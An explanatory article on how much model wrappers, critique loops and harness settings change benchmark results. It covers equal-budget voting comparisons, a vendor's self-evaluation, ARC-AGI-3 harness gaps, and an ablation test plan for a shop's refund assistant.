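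How much a wrapper appears to help can depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the wrapper around GPT-OSS-20B. On 100 tasks that involved predicting the charges in a legal case, the new wrapper raised the model's success rate on one attempt by 25.14 points, putting it 16.05 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B in the original wrapper. With 64 attempts per task, the gain shrank to 3 points, and the smaller model was 4 points behind the larger one. The new wrapper had mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

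For refunds, that is still an improvement, because each customer gets one decision. A mathematician who can check every candidate proof cares more about whether at least one of many attempts succeeds.

Wrappers can also enable a model to do new tasks by changing the information it receives. In a question-answering test by Kim and colleagues, the original wrapper repeated the question as its second search and never found the page about a film's producer in 128 runs. The rewritten wrapper searched for the name it had just found. It reached the page in 125 runs and gave the right answer in 122.

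### Critique against voting at the same cost

A critique loop makes the model write more text, which can raise accuracy whatever the text contains. A loop with three rounds of criticism and revision takes seven calls, so the fair comparison is with generating seven independent answers and keeping the most common one, a method known as self-consistency. If each answer is independently right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time.

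*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared each of seven methods with voting that used the same number of generated tokens, counting those used for critiques. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei generated one set of 16 answers to each question, then drew smaller sets from it to estimate how accurate voting would be at any number of tokens.

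No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, a method did reliably worse, although only two of those differences remained significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, Self-Refine scored 66.7 per cent and voting scored 73.0 per cent using the same amount of compute.

Self-Refine also had the same accuracy as a single answer in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Either its revisions hardly ever changed whether an answer was right, or they corrected as many answers as they spoiled. Reflexion never retried with the smallest model, because that model judged all its answers correct. Logging how often a loop revises or retries would reveal this sort of failure, which a final score can hide.

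In another test, Mirzaei asked the model to pick the best of eight of its own answers, then compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. For the 3-billion-parameter model, taking the most common answer was 17.3 points more accurate on competition mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods differed by 1.3 points on that benchmark and 2.0 on the other, too little to distinguish from chance. Larger models may well judge better still, but none of these results covers a frontier model or a checker that uses outside tools.

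*Refining Over Resampling* seems to contradict these findings, but little of the gain it reports came from the critique. Critique followed by voting scored 58.0 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test, against 29.4 per cent for voting alone. Both methods started from eight answers, but the critique version put each answer through four rounds of three further calls, making 104 calls against eight. The paper states that this is not an equal-budget comparison. A more informative test removed the critique but kept the other calls. The score was then 55.6 per cent, so the critique accounted for 2.4 of the 28.6 points.

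The evidence on discussion between several copies of a model is less settled. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that voting did at least as well as debate, and that self-refinement used extra tokens for little improvement. It also found that debate beat a single agent that generated the same number of tokens, which contradicts an earlier equal-budget study by Tran and Kiela.

Voting only works on answers that a program can count, such as "approve", "refuse" and "ask", so it can't choose between two polite messages. It also makes a mistake more likely when most drafts share it. If the toaster case misleads four drafts out of five, a majority of five drafts will be right only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single draft. A critique that sends the model back to rule 2 could do better, but this would need to be tested on refund requests.

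### A company's evaluation of its own product

Leni is an AI business analyst developed by a company of the same name. In July 2026 the company's founder, Dastidar, published an evaluation that separates the effect of Leni's checking loop from that of the rest of the wrapper. The company chose and ran the tests itself, and nobody has replicated the results independently.

The clearest results come from 400 SpreadsheetBench tasks, where one wrong cell fails the task. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the file, an ordinary spreadsheet program recalculates every formula, and a small model trained by the company checks the new values against the instructions. If the small model flags a problem, Claude can try to fix it.

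| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 80.25% |
| With the company's prompts and tools | 89.75% |
| With the checking loop as well | 91.25% |

The loop therefore supplied 1.5 of the 11 points, or six tasks. The small model flagged eight wrong files and missed another 32, and Claude repaired six of the eight. These counts give the catch rate of 20 per cent (8 of 40) and the fix rate of 75 per cent (6 of 8) used in the earlier example of a ten-step chain. Dastidar reports no false alarms, but 26 tasks went into a second round because the agent had changed its output in the first, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flags.

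When Claude checked the files it had made, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. That fits the evidence that models judge their own work poorly, but the difference is only four tasks, and each setup was run only once. The small model was also independent and specially trained, so we can't tell from this test which of these mattered. Using a frontier model from another company as the checker would have helped to separate them.

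The baseline is also weak, because the 80.25 per cent comes from a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt, not from a run under the company's own conditions. The two versions therefore can't be compared task by task. Two runs of the full system disagreed on 11 of the 400 tasks, mostly because of server failures in one run, and Dastidar advises treating differences below about 3 points as unresolved. The count of six repairs is somewhat more reliable than that warning suggests, because the company took it from the log of a single run.

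GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions that require tools such as a web browser. Leni answered 75.2 per cent of the 165 validation questions correctly on one attempt, and 83.0 per cent if a question counts as solved when any run solved it. The company had earlier published 77.6 per cent, which mixed the two measures. The bare model's score of about 60 per cent is an internal estimate. The answers are public, and the one-attempt score would fall to 70.9 per cent if every correct run that came across a suspicious web address counted as a failure.

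On the 53 easiest GAIA questions, Leni mostly failed on the same questions each time. It answered 43 or 44 correctly in each of four full runs, and 47 (89 per cent) correctly in at least one of three runs. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for three runs would have exceeded 99 per cent.

Dastidar did not compare the loop with several attempts on the same token budget, or publish how much delay the loop adds. A shop would need both figures before paying for something similar.

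### Two wrappers for GPT-6 Astra

A much larger wrapper effect appeared in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and its score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results in two wrappers, at several levels of reasoning effort. Costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

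| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are each wrapper's best and come from different effort levels. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort.

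The Standard harness already lets the model carry forward notes of its choice, so having notes does not by itself explain the gap. The Provider Adapter adds two of OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how the two settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol. The official wrapper discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each step. With both settings on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

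OpenAI gives no separate score for each feature, so we can't separate the two effects. It also trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so an unfamiliar set-up may account for part of the gap. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, though ARC Prize ran the September test. Measuring the value of the notes alone would require running the Standard harness with note-taking switched off.

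Compaction seems to help in the games, whereas compression lowered scores in the programming tests by Hu and colleagues. This is probably because the summaries in the games replaced text that the program would otherwise have deleted, while those in the programming tests replaced details that the model could still have used.

Comparing models tested in different wrappers can also exaggerate the progress between them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

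### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

Some results suggest that a better model might make a wrapper redundant. Hu and colleagues compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Replacing a minimal wrapper with one called OpenHands added 13.60 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.47 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had fewer failures left to fix, but that explains only part of the drop, because OpenHands also removed a smaller share of them (16 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the older model).

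In tests on 300 similar tasks, the advantage of a complex wrapper was 6.00 points with Qwen3-Max and 2.67 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Among DeepSeek's models, the advantage was small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones and only 0.6 points for the strongest. On more open-ended programming tasks, however, only the stronger models consistently benefited from the complex wrapper.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on the wrapper. Five models attempted the same questions three times in each of three wrappers. The prediction was wrong. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst wrapper was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the test, and 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

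Those two figures leave out runs affected by a software defect. Counting the affected runs as failures gives gaps of 14 and 10 points. The simplest wrapper also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the gaps are not entirely due to how the wrappers organised the work.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) tested a wrapper that turns routine browser steps into reusable code, and found the largest gain with the smallest model. With the wrapper, each of three models completed about 45 per cent of website tasks. With plain tool use, gpt-oss-120b completed 30.0 per cent and a 4-billion-parameter model completed 6.7 per cent.

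Test design can make a wrapper's gain appear to grow or shrink with model size. Wang and Huang point out that the gain appears to grow when the wrapper barely helps tiny models, and to shrink when the larger models complete the tasks perfectly. They conclude that their four model sizes can't settle how the gain changes with size.

Most plausibly, wrappers lose value where they compensate for a weakness that newer models no longer have, and keep it where they supply something no model can have, such as last week's refund rules or a block on unauthorised payments. This is a guess, because few of these tests isolate a critique loop, retrieval or notes. A shop that changes its model should repeat its own removal tests.

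### A test plan for the refund assistant

Staff label each of 300 past requests with the right decision, including some requests with missing photographs and some involving clearance items. Nobody may use these requests to write prompts or notes. The shop keeps the model version, the policy and the collection of notes fixed, and turns off note-writing so that the order of requests can't affect the results. The shop simulates all payments.

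**2. Run these versions on every request, five times each:**

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A. Full wrapper | The reference for C to H |
| B. One call with the whole policy in the prompt | The total effect of the wrapper |
| C. A without past cases | Retrieval of cases |
| D. A without notes | Notes |
| E. A without the CHECK prompt | The critique loop |
| F. A without the rules in code | The program's check |
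| G. A without either check | Overlap between the two |
| H. E with a vote over several drafts, at the same average cost as A | Whether critique beats extra drafts |
| I. A without the review of actions | Protection against wrong payments |

**3. Measures beyond accuracy.** For each version, the program reports the share of requests decided correctly on a single attempt and on all five attempts. Success on at least one of the five is useful only for diagnosis. The program also counts wrong payments, wrong refusals, unreadable answers and requests passed to staff, and logs how often each component changed a decision. It reports the cost per correct decision, including input tokens and staff time, and the median and 95th-percentile delay.

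**4. Compare the versions request by request.** To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two versions, the program draws 300 requests at random from the original 300, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference. It does this several thousand times. All five runs of a request stay together, as in the method Starace used, because they are not independent. Crashed runs count as failures in the main result, and a second result leaves them out.

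**5. The number of requests limits what the test can detect.** If removing a component changes the outcome of one request in ten, a single run of 300 requests measures the difference to within about 3.6 points either way. Measuring a gain as small as Leni's 1.5 points to within 1.5 points would take about 1,700 requests. Repeated runs reduce the error from varying outputs, but they can't replace a wider range of requests.

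**6. The shop should set its decision rules before the first run.** For example, it could keep the critique loop only if A beats both E and H on success in all five attempts, without making more wrong payments. If the result is unclear, it would keep the cheaper version and collect more marked requests. It should keep the review of actions unless that review blocks too many legitimate refunds, because a serious wrong payment may be too rare to appear among 300 requests.
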